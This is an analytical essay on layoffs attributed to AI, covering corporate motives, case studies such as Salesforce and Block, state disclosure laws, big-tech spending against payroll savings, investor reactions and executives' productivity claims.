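The count also depends on which categories are included. Challenger lists "technological update" separately from AI, though some of those cuts may be due to AI. The economics blog Econbrowser (2026) calculated that adding all of them would raise AI's share of the 2025 cuts from 4.5 to 6.2 per cent. Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025, since updated) is a much looser tally that includes automation as well as AI and draws on earnings calls and press reports. By early October it had reached more than 170,000 for 2026, when Challenger's tally stood at about 120,000.

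Even when a layoff is accurately attributed to AI, the technology may not be doing the work of the people who were dismissed. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles" (CBS News, 2026). A company that dismisses salespeople to pay for chips can therefore be counted in the same category as one that replaces its phone staff with a chatbot. Meta's memo describes job cuts that offset its investments, but most readers of a headline about AI layoffs will imagine AI taking over the work.

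### Reasons to name AI and reasons to deny it

Altman is the best-known executive to say that AI washing exists. At a summit in India in February 2026, he told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", while others were really replacing people with AI. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he did not know the proportions. Acknowledging AI washing suited him, because layoffs wrongly blamed on AI add to public anger at his industry. But in the same interview he also said, less conveniently for OpenAI, that he expected the real effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years.

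Chief executives are franker in private. *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?* (Brady, 2026) describes a dinner in New York where one guest said, "I'd rather focus on AI than falling demand," because it made a company look ahead of the curve. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, thinks companies use AI to explain thin margins and lost revenue that really come from handling cautious customers and geopolitical tension badly. Over-hiring gives companies a similar motive. A chief executive who doubled the staff in 2021 and is now laying off half of them can cite AI instead of admitting a mistake.

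Brady adds that naming AI pushes the remaining staff to learn the tools. In an extreme case, Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, laid off almost 80 per cent of his employees because they would not adopt AI. AI was the real reason for those layoffs, though it had not taken over anyone's job. Investors may also welcome AI as an explanation for layoffs. Dennis Tourish, who studies leadership at the University of Sussex, told The New Republic that executives copy one another until laying people off becomes "a fad".

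According to Fortune (2026), the research firm Forrester extends the term "AI-washing" to companies that cut staff too early, expecting savings that AI has not yet delivered. These employers may be wrong without being dishonest. If they sincerely expect AI to do the work, they have given their real reason for the layoffs, but they have presented a forecast as if it had already come true.

Other executives defend naming AI as the cause of layoffs. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, told staff that he could either cut jobs gradually over years or be honest about where AI was taking the company and act at once. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which provides internet security, described in *The Wall Street Journal* the kind of worker he had made "obsolete". Evan Spiegel of Snap cited AI when he cut about 1,000 people, 16 per cent of the staff, in April 2026. Brian Armstrong of the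 cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was vaguer. He wanted to recover the speed of a start-up "with AI at our core", which could mean that AI now does the work of the 14 per cent of staff who lost their jobs, or only that Coinbase wants to seem modern.

Executives can face a backlash when they speak candidly about AI. On 19 May 2026 Bill Winters, chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, told investors that AI was replacing "lower-value human capital". He later apologised on LinkedIn for upsetting colleagues. Weeks later Richard White, a co-founder of the Australian software company WiseTech, told a conference that it was easy to persuade people they were "stupid to be paying $100 for labor" when AI cost $2. The company's chief executive, Zubin Appoo, received a handwritten threat of violence that included comments about his family.

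Companies also have a political reason not to say they replaced workers with AI, since anyone drafting a tax or limit on automation could cite them as an example. A third reason is legal risk, because once an employer tells a state agency in writing that a machine has replaced people, unions and dismissed workers can quote the statement in a dispute and ask for proof that the machine works.

Executives have more reason to name AI as the cause of a layoff when they talk to investors than when they write to staff or regulators. The same cut may therefore count as an AI layoff in one source and not in another.

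### Four questions to ask about a case

Outsiders can't read an executive's mind, but they can often find out enough about the company to judge whether the explanation fits.

1. Was the tool working before the cut? A trial or a plan is not enough. The best evidence is a measured share of the work that the tool was already doing, at an acceptable quality, for some months.
2. Do the jobs that went match what the tool does? A customer-service bot can explain cuts in a call centre but not in the legal department.
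3. Where did the work go? If the company moved it to a cheaper country, gave it to contractors or soon hired people to do it again, AI did not replace the workers, or did so only briefly.
4. Had the company over-hired? A firm whose headcount had raced ahead of its business would probably have cut jobs anyway.

The first three help to show whether AI could do the work. The fourth concerns what would have happened without AI, so a company can pass the first three and still have exaggerated AI's role in the layoff. Failing the first does not prove bad faith.

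In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal. It said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the decision, conceding that it had not considered everything it should have in its assessment. The bank seems to have believed its own figures. Its employees had a union that could challenge those figures within weeks, which few American office workers have.

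In 2024 Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of the service, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna kept the assistant, so AI had replaced some of the work, but less than the company had first thought.

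**Salesforce** has the strongest claim of these companies that AI led to its job cuts, because they came in customer support, where its AI tool was already in use. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that he had reduced the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. Agentforce, the company's AI product for answering customers, had been running on its own help site since October 2024 and was handling about half of the conversations there by the time Benioff spoke. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected people into other departments, so fewer than 4,000 people were dismissed.

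The bot's work probably does not explain the whole 44 per cent cut in support staff. It takes the simple questions first, so the half of conversations it handles probably took up well under half of the staff's hours. Salesforce had also hired heavily during the pandemic, as Benioff admitted when he cut about a tenth of all staff in January 2023. He also sells Agentforce, and the cuts in his own support department help him advertise it. The New Republic stresses that he had doubted AI layoffs only six weeks before he announced these. But he described the reduction as already made, so he was probably shrinking the department while he expressed the doubts.

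Whether AI caused the layoffs at Block is harder to judge. In February 2026 the company cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000, and Dorsey said AI had made a new way of working possible. Block had built an AI agent called Goose and released it to the public a year earlier. But Goose began mainly as a tool for programmers, and cuts of about 40 per cent are very unlikely to have been limited to programming jobs.

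Block's case is weakest on the fourth question. Its headcount grew from about 3,800 at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later, and Dorsey imposed a ceiling of 12,000 in 2023, before he was talking about AI in these terms. He has since conceded that Block over-hired during the pandemic, but says it corrected the mistake in 2024. Even after the cut, it has over 50% more employees than in 2019. AI may well have led him to cut deeper and faster, but much of the reduction looks like a reversal of earlier over-hiring.

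**Standard Chartered** announced cuts of 15 per cent by 2030, and most of the automation has still to happen, so Winters was making a forecast that can't be judged yet. The New Republic calls the plan pure replacement of people by AI because the bank had met its 2026 financial targets a year early, but a bank that has met its targets may cut costs to set higher ones. The third question will matter most here, because Standard Chartered runs much of its back-office work from service centres in India, Malaysia, China and Poland. A fair test would have to follow headcount there as well as in London and Singapore.

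None of the five cases is a clear example of AI washing in which the technology played no part. The more common fault is naming only the most flattering of several causes for a layoff.

### Which explanation gets attention

Laid-off workers and their sympathisers give their own accounts of these cuts, often on the same social networks as the executives. Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, tried to measure whose posts attract more attention. He is an independent researcher in Bengaluru, and he collected 763 posts from 20 to 27 May 2026. He called one group "capital", for posts about opportunity and productivity, and the other "labour", for posts about job loss. He scored each post by the reactions to it:

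score = likes + 2 × reposts + 1.5 × quotes

He first searched for phrases such as "AI will create jobs" and "replaced by AI" and found 392 posts. The two groups had almost the same average score, and he blamed spam, irony and news links for blurring the difference. He then picked 20 well-known accounts by hand, ten for each group. The capital list included Altman, Pichai and Nadella, and the labour list consisted largely of journalists, analysts and critics of the industry. In the 96 posts this yielded, the capital posts scored 3.1 times as high on average. When he combined both methods and collected more posts, they scored 4.2 times as high.

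Bose argues that follower counts alone don't explain the gap in scores between capital and labour accounts. In the sample of 96, the capital accounts averaged 6.7 million followers, about nine times the labour accounts' 725,000. When he divided each score by the natural logarithm of the account's followers, a gap of 2.7 times remained.

That correction is very weak. The logarithms of the two averages are about 15.7 and 13.5, so dividing by them removes only a seventh of the gap. Dividing by the number of followers would reverse the result, giving the labour posts about three times as many points per follower. This overcorrects, since large accounts normally get fewer reactions per follower, but it shows that the result depends on the choice of correction. Bose also ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the two influences, and the difference between the groups then fell just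 short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

The sample of 96 posts is also narrower than the list of 20 names suggests. Several accounts returned no posts, and Bose reports that the only accounts in the sample with more than 300,000 followers belonged to Altman, Pichai and Trung Phan, a technology journalist. Bose's follower averages match exactly if Pichai wrote 49 of the posts, Altman 12 and Phan all 35 on the labour side. The corrected figure would then compare two famous chief executives with one journalist and include no laid-off workers.

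Bose found no gap when he repeated the exercise with 647 posts from ten Reddit forums. He acknowledges most of these limits, including the single week and the convenience sample. His study supports the claim that Altman and Pichai attract far more attention on X than a journalist does, but it can't establish that X favours the employers' explanation of layoffs over the workers'.

### Rules that make employers give a reason

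Governments could reduce this guesswork by legally requiring employers to say whether AI contributed to a layoff. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act already requires American employers above a certain size to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and several states have their own versions. In 2025 New York's labour department added a question to its notices asking whether AI or automation had contributed.

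Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer cited AI on a New York layoff notice in the year after the change. Nationally, employers were citing AI in a fifth of the cuts they announced. Some of the difference may be innocent, since a company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres can truthfully say that AI did not replace the workers. But the absence of any such notices in a state with many banks and media companies suggests that employers answer differently on an official form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is compulsory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

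New York's legislature has tried to go further. In June 2026 both houses passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). These reports could reveal hiring freezes, which layoff notices miss. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) described the campaign to persuade her.

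California's law requires more of employers than New York's question. Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination "in whole or in substantial part". The employer's notice must then name the job functions that the technology will take over, according to the bill's summary on CalMatters, and the state must publish quarterly totals. Outsiders can check the listed functions against the second question above.

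The law has gaps. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the amendment leaves the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. The penalty for a faulty notice is at most $500 a day, which is trivial for a large company. The phrase "substantial part" is also open to dispute, especially where a company had over-hired as well. An earlier version, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would also have required employers to report when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI. Littler describes the signed law as covering layoffs, relocations and terminations.

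Reports differ on when California's requirement begins. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives 1 January, and Giella gives July 2027. Either way, California will have no results to compare with New York's until well into 2027. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in layoff notices whether AI or other technological change played a part, under a law Governor Ned Lamont signed that June.

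US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI, and the department would publish the results. Hawley justified it with a projection of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment within five years, the same range as Amodei's forecast. Three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026, and one of them, Sara Jacobs, said it would also gather data on hiring and retraining. The proposal was still a bill in December 2026, so outside the few states with their own rules, employers can still decide whether to mention AI.

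## Why cutting staff appeals to executives and investors

Employers can usually choose whether to blame AI for a layoff, but listed companies must publish quarterly accounts. Anyone can use those accounts to check the common explanation that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are cutting staff to pay for data centres.

### The data-centre bill

Amazon's capital expenditure was $128 billion in 2025. In October 2026 Andy Jassy told investors that he still expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, largely on AI data centres (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have also raised their spending plans since January. Fitzgerald calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that the four companies together spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

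The table lists his record of their plans beside each company's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. The cash figures come from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) ("Five tech giants report results, three with negative free cash flow").

| Company | 2026 spending plan in January | 2026 spending plan in October | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
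|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |

Microsoft's plan was $175 billion in July. It fell because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, not because Microsoft wanted less of it. Data centres contributed to Alphabet's shortfall, but so did the stocks of its own AI chips that it was building up to sell and a $5.2 billion fine it paid to the European Union.

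A company that is building fast can report record profits while its free cash flow is negative. When Amazon buys a server, it pays at once but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the server. It subtracts only one year's share, called depreciation, from each year's profit. Amazon (2026) reported a third-quarter operating margin of 13.9 per cent, the highest in its history. Over the twelve months to September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, but it spent $42.4 billion more than that on property and equipment. A year earlier, it had $14.8 billion left over.

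The credit-rating agency S&P expects free cash flow at these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until about 2029. None of the four is about to run out of money. Meta, for example, holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). But selling new shares would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, and borrowing would mean paying interest, so investors would rather Meta found some of the money in its own budget.

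After Amazon announced its $200 billion spending plan in February 2026, its finance chief told investors that the company would "work very hard to offset that with efficiencies and cost reductions", the BBC reported in an article republished by BusinessGhana. Amazon had announced its second large round of corporate job cuts the week before. Mark Zuckerberg spoke more directly to his own staff, describing a trade-off between paying for AI and keeping the same number of people at a company meeting, according to Black Enterprise, which cited Reuters.

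Google does not fit this account well. The BBC at first listed it with the others because of remarks its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, made to investors in February, but later withdrew the claim, explaining that the discussion had not been about the workforce. By August, Alphabet had told investors that it planned to increase its headcount, according to Fortune (2026).

### What a smaller payroll saves

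The companies do not publish how much they save by cutting jobs, so any estimate needs an assumption about what each job costs. Suppose, for illustration, that an Amazon corporate employee costs $300,000 a year and a Meta employee $400,000, counting salary, shares, benefits and office space. Cutting 30,000 jobs, as Amazon did in October 2025 and January 2026, would then save $9 billion a year, and cutting 8,000, as Meta did in May 2026, would save $3.2 billion.

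| | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| As a share of 2026 capital expenditure | 4 per cent of $220 billion | 2 per cent of $140 billion |
| As a share of the recent cash shortfall | 21 per cent of $42.4 billion (twelve months) | 38 per cent of $2.1 billion (one quarter, against a quarter's saving) |
| Jobs needed to close that shortfall | about 141,000 | about 21,000 |
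| As a share of yearly depreciation on 2026 spending | 33 per cent of $27.5 billion | 18 per cent of $17.5 billion |

Job cuts on this scale can't pay for the data centres. To close its shortfall through payroll alone, Amazon would have to dismiss about two-fifths of the 350,000 corporate staff it had before the cuts began, and Meta would have to dismiss about 30 per cent of its remaining employees. Meta's operating profit fell in the third quarter mainly because of a $9.89 billion charge for settling claims about teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That one charge equals about three years of savings on the 8,000 salaries.

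The savings look much bigger beside free cash flow, which is a small difference between two large numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's operations brought in about $31.9 billion and the company spent $31.08 billion, leaving $784 million, going by the figures in PPC Land. The assumed saving of $0.8 billion a quarter is only 2.5 per cent of the cash coming in, but it is about as large as the amount left over. A cut of that size would appeal to a finance chief who wants to report positive free cash flow.

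The match is less close than it appears. Technology companies pay part of each salary in their own shares, which reduces profit but doesn't use cash directly. If a third of the $400,000 is in shares, the cash saving falls to about $0.53 billion a quarter. Severance pay also delays the benefit. Amazon set aside $1.8 billion for severance in the third quarter of 2025, mostly for the October round. If that round's 14,000 jobs cost $300,000 a year each, the savings would cover the severance in about five months.

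A third comparison uses depreciation, which is how the spending affects reported profit. If 60 per cent of the spending goes on chips and servers that last 5.5 years, and the rest on buildings and power equipment that last 25, each year's depreciation is about an eighth of the original cost. Amazon's $220 billion would then reduce its profits by $27.5 billion a year, and the saving on staff would offset a third of that.

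This comparison makes the savings from job cuts look relatively large because it counts only one year of building. If Amazon spent $220 billion a year for four years, yearly depreciation would reach $110 billion, while the 30,000 job cuts would still save $9 billion, or 8 per cent of that. Depreciation also depends heavily on how long a company assumes its servers will last. When Meta decided in January 2025 to assume 5.5 years, it expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion, which would raise reported profit by nearly as much as cutting 8,000 jobs.

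The savings are more tempting when compared with profit. Amazon's profit was $20.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $83 billion a year at that rate. After federal tax at 21 per cent, a saving of $9 billion would add about $7.1 billion, or nearly 9 per cent. If the ratio of share price to profit stayed the same, the share price would rise by the same percentage. This assumes that the company loses nothing useful when 30,000 people leave, which investors seem to doubt, judging by share prices.

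Spending only partly explains the timing of the cuts. When Amazon announced its first large round in October 2025, its free cash flow over the previous year was still positive, although it may have been preparing for higher spending later. Microsoft has the healthiest cash flow of the four but made the largest exit offer. Alphabet had a bigger shortfall than Meta, but its compulsory cuts in 2026 were tiny. A shortage of cash may push a company to cut jobs, but these four companies did not cut in proportion to their shortages.

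Terrence Rohan, a technology investor who has sat on many boards, told the BBC that big companies are "playing a game of inches" and will take any saving they can get. Anne Hoecker, who leads the technology practice at the consultancy Bain, told the BBC that job cuts may offset little of what companies spend on AI but reassure investors that executives are keeping spending under control.

### How share prices respond

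Mark Ma, who teaches business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, has studied whether investors reward layoffs that companies link to AI. He and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. They combined these with thousands of financial reports and millions of employee reviews from the website Glassdoor. Their wider project on attitudes to AI covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

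Announcements of AI investment and AI layoffs rose together. Ma argues in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the two are linked, because managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return quickly, and the quickest way is to cut the wage bill. Some companies in the study dismissed people before investing, to free up money. The joint rise is weaker evidence about companies in general, because both kinds of announcement became common after ChatGPT appeared and would have risen together even if different firms had made them.

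The average share-price return on these layoff announcements was close to zero. For more than half of them it was negative or close to zero. Researchers usually judge such events by the abnormal return, which takes out the movement of the whole market:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

If the market rises by 2 per cent on the day a company announces layoffs, and the company's share, which normally moves with the market, rises by only 0.5 per cent, the abnormal return is −1.5 per cent. An average abnormal return near zero can mean that investors ignored most of the announcements, that large gains and losses cancelled out, or that investors had expected the cuts and the price had already moved.

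Ma's example of a big gain is Block, whose shares jumped on the news that Jack Dorsey was cutting about 40 per cent of the staff. Cuts that deep change a company's profits far more than Amazon's smaller cuts did. Other chief executives almost certainly noticed the jump, and one very visible success may influence them more than an average across hundreds of lesser-known companies.

Other evidence suggests that investors respond to layoffs neutrally or slightly negatively. According to Particle News, Goldman Sachs matched layoff announcements to what companies said when they reported results, and found that shares fell by about 2 per cent on average. Companies that announced cuts had faster growth in capital expenditure, debt and interest costs than others in their industries, and slower growth in profits, so investors may have been reacting to the financial trouble behind the layoffs. In an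 earlier study, which was not about AI, the economist Eve Caroli and her co-authors found that announcements of job losses set off angry posts on Twitter and reduced the companies' market value.

CNBC's count of layoffs linked to AI has had more publicity than any of these studies but is much weaker evidence. Of the 23 companies it covered, 13 were trading lower on 15 May 2026 than on the day they announced the cuts, as Briefs reported in *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026). If every share had an even chance of rising or falling, 13 or more out of 23 would fall about a third of the time. The average drop of 25 per cent covers only the shares that fell, and the count used raw prices over periods of different lengths. Salesforce was down 32 per cent, but software shares fell sharply in early 2026 because investors feared that AI would replace the products. The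 list is also described as S&P 500 companies but includes Fiverr, a small freelance marketplace that is not in the index.

Investors have reacted far more strongly to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent on 29 October, their biggest one-day fall since the company went public, although revenue at Google Cloud had doubled in a year. Disappointing advertising sales and a fall in net profit contributed. Meta's shares fell 7 per cent after its results, and Amazon's fell by about the same in after-hours trading. Investors responded better to Microsoft, which still had cash left over. These reactions give chief executives a good reason to look thrifty, even if investors do not reward layoffs as such.

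In October, though, Jassy mostly offered investors growth. He predicted that AWS would grow by 40 per cent in each of the next two years and could have over $1 trillion in sales within five to ten years. The saving on 30,000 salaries is minor by comparison. Amazon expects to make far more from renting out its data centres than from cutting its own office staff, so replacing those staff is probably not its main reason for building them.

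### Pay, votes and directors' duties

Big technology companies pay their chief executives mostly in shares. Jassy's salary is $365,000, but in 2021 Amazon granted him shares then worth about $212 million, which become his over ten years. Microsoft paid Satya Nadella $96.5 million in the year to June 2025, about $84 million of it in shares. A 9 per cent rise, as in the earlier calculation, would add about $19 million to the value of Jassy's whole $212 million award.

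Share awards reward executives for anything that raises the share price, whether layoffs or new products. Jassy therefore gains when savings on wages raise the price, while the people who lose their jobs lose those wages and benefit only through any shares they have kept. The share price does not reflect what happens to them afterwards.

The law gives directors a lot of freedom, although executives sometimes imply that it leaves them no choice. American courts rarely overrule a business decision that informed directors made in good faith. Amazon's board could have kept all 30,000 people, arguing that they would be useful later, and a shareholder who sued would have had little hope of winning. But in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, a Delaware judge ruled that directors of a for-profit corporation may not openly follow a policy of not maximising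 its value for shareholders. A chief executive can therefore be generous to staff, as long as he describes it as good for the business.

Shareholders at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could in principle press their boards to replace the chief executive, although Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of its votes. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds about 61 per cent of the votes with about 13 per cent of the shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. He takes a salary of $1. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it can use to raise money and pay staff without weakening his control.

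This arrangement weakens the excuse that investors forced Meta's layoffs. Jassy can plausibly say that investors would punish him for ignoring costs. Zuckerberg's investors can sell their shares but cannot remove him, and he kept spending after the shares fell in October. No outside shareholder could have forced him to cut 8,000 jobs to offset part of the AI bill. He still had reasons to care about the share price, because a low one makes it more expensive to pay engineers in shares and reduces his own wealth.

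OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors may openly accept a lower profit to serve the company's stated purpose. Delaware law requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Employees, and office workers whose jobs the company's products might replace, could reasonably claim to be among the people materially affected. Amodei's suggestion that rich companies might one day go on paying people who no longer produce anything would be easier to defend at such a company than at Amazon.

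Few people can enforce the duty, however. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. An investment fund can easily own that many, but a clerk laid off by one of Anthropic's customers has no right to sue under this rule.

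Both companies have added other checks. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company and appoints its directors. Anthropic gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of its board over time. These bodies could restrain a chief executive who put profit far ahead of the mission, but they are more likely to step in over a dangerous model than over a customer's decision to cut jobs.

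### Why filings and essays differ

Different legal risks explain some of the contrast between what executives tell investors and what they tell everyone else. If the prospectus for a public share sale contains an important false statement, buyers can sue the company for their losses without proving that it meant to deceive them. For other statements, including those on earnings calls, investors must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

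That broader rule can cover an essay, a podcast or a tweet if it misleads investors about something important. In 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take his car company, Tesla, private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of misleading investors, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. Vagueness protects most essays, because courts treat general optimism as sales talk that no sensible investor would rely on. Zuckerberg therefore risks very little by promising everyone an AI tutor. He would risk more by claiming that AI had cut Meta's costs by a particular sum.

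The difference is clearest at Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written so much about jobs. Anthropic's prospectus describes job displacement as a risk to the company, as Chakravorti complained, while Amodei's June 2026 essay described it as a danger to society.

The two texts are also hard to reconcile because Amodei was asking the public to buy shares in a company while campaigning for governments to tax companies like it more heavily, at shareholders' expense.

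### What a court case revealed about OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. The case forced both sides to hand over private emails and notes, a kind of evidence about motive that outsiders rarely get.

In 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it, Brockman wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also worried about telling Musk that OpenAI was committed to being a non-profit if it was going to change course a few months later. Musk's lawyers offered the entries as proof that personal wealth had been a motive from early on.

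OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the diary selectively and that he too had wanted a for-profit company, with himself in control and holding most of the shares. Emails from the period support that. The founders believed that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so a for-profit company could serve the mission as well as make money. Brockman, like many founders, may have wanted both.

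In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to him. The diary is good evidence that one of those leaders thought about becoming very rich while the organisation was telling the public about benefiting humanity. It is much weaker evidence about Altman, who told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI, and it is unrelated to layoffs, which nobody at OpenAI was discussing then.

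### The case that profit and benefit go together

Defenders of the companies argue that a technology can both help people and make money, since customers normally pay only for things they find useful. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI follows that pattern, even the enormous profits that Jassy has in mind would be a small part of the total gain.

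Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century in which competitors usually copied good ideas and drove prices down. Competition in AI could turn out weaker, because few companies can match the four that plan to spend over $700 billion this year. So far, though, the price of using a model of any given ability has fallen steeply. His estimate also leaves out how gains and losses are shared among individuals. For example, a change that ends one person's career may save millions of customers a few dollars each.

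A useful product does not in itself justify layoffs, because a company can sell it without dismissing anyone. The usual defence of layoffs is that savings on routine work pay for better products and for jobs elsewhere. But the owners may keep the money instead, as they did at the firm in the first section that cut 200 jobs and left its price unchanged.

Some researchers doubt that layoffs serve the owners either. Fortune (2026) reported that the consultancy Gartner found job cuts about as common at companies with high returns on AI as at those with low or negative returns. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, said of the cuts, "That's not where the value is." The companies with the largest gains were using AI to help their staff do more. Ma found that employees' feelings about AI predicted a firm's productivity well, while managers' feelings did not. He concludes that frightening the staff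 destroys part of the gain managers hope for. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people at a struggling company have more reason to fear for their jobs.

If Ma is right, shareholders and employees have more interests in common than the share awards suggest, and the pressure for cuts comes largely from managers who need results within a quarter or two. He is not optimistic that managers will resist cutting staff. He told the Miami Herald that AI still costs more than the people it would replace in many professions, and that he expects mass layoffs within five to ten years as the price falls.

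## Do the productivity claims hold?

A company that cuts staff because of AI is betting that its remaining employees can produce as much as before. Executives increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), even though the effects of AI are not clear in economy-wide figures. Most of the numbers executives quote measure something other than output per worker.

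### What the executives count

The best-known figure is the share of new code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai said at a Google Cloud conference in 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code and that engineers approved it, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. In October 2024 he had put the share at more than a quarter. The increase shows that Google's engineers work very differently now, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce, because writing code takes up only part of their day and they have to check what the AI wrote.

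Suppose an engineer spends two hours of an eight-hour day writing code, and AI does three-quarters of the writing, saving her an hour and a half. If she then spends an hour checking the result, the same work takes seven and a half hours, and her output per hour rises by about 7 per cent. Pichai has given a similar figure. In June 2025, when AI was supplying roughly 30 per cent of Google's code, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Google estimated AI had made its engineers 10 per cent faster.

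Some companies count pull requests instead. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before merging it into the main program. *Vibe Coding* reports that Stripe, a payments company, merges over 1,300 pull requests a week in which AI agents wrote all the code. This count is closer to a measure of output than the share of code written by AI, because Stripe accepted each change. But a programmer can double the count by splitting one change into two, and a corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a new feature.

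Claims about time saved depend on what would have happened otherwise. In August 2024 Andy Jassy wrote that an AI assistant had cut the time to upgrade a typical Amazon application to a newer version of the Java programming language from 50 developer-days to a few hours. He estimated it had saved 4,500 developer-years. The estimate assumes that people would have done all those upgrades by hand, but Amazon might have left many old programs alone. The same uncertainty applies to Microsoft's reported call-centre saving of $500 million.

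METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes between how much AI speeds up work and how much it adds to the work's value. With AI, a researcher may build an interactive chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but they would never have spent a week on it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, academics, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

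Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before.

Executives also say that AI speeds up product development. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has said that one talented person can now finish what used to need a big team. Outsiders can rarely test such claims, because a company decides when a project begins and what counts as finished. A company could also release products faster by putting less into each one.

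### Trials on single tasks

The evidence that AI helps with particular tasks is much better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least experienced gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting, but it was not assigned at random.

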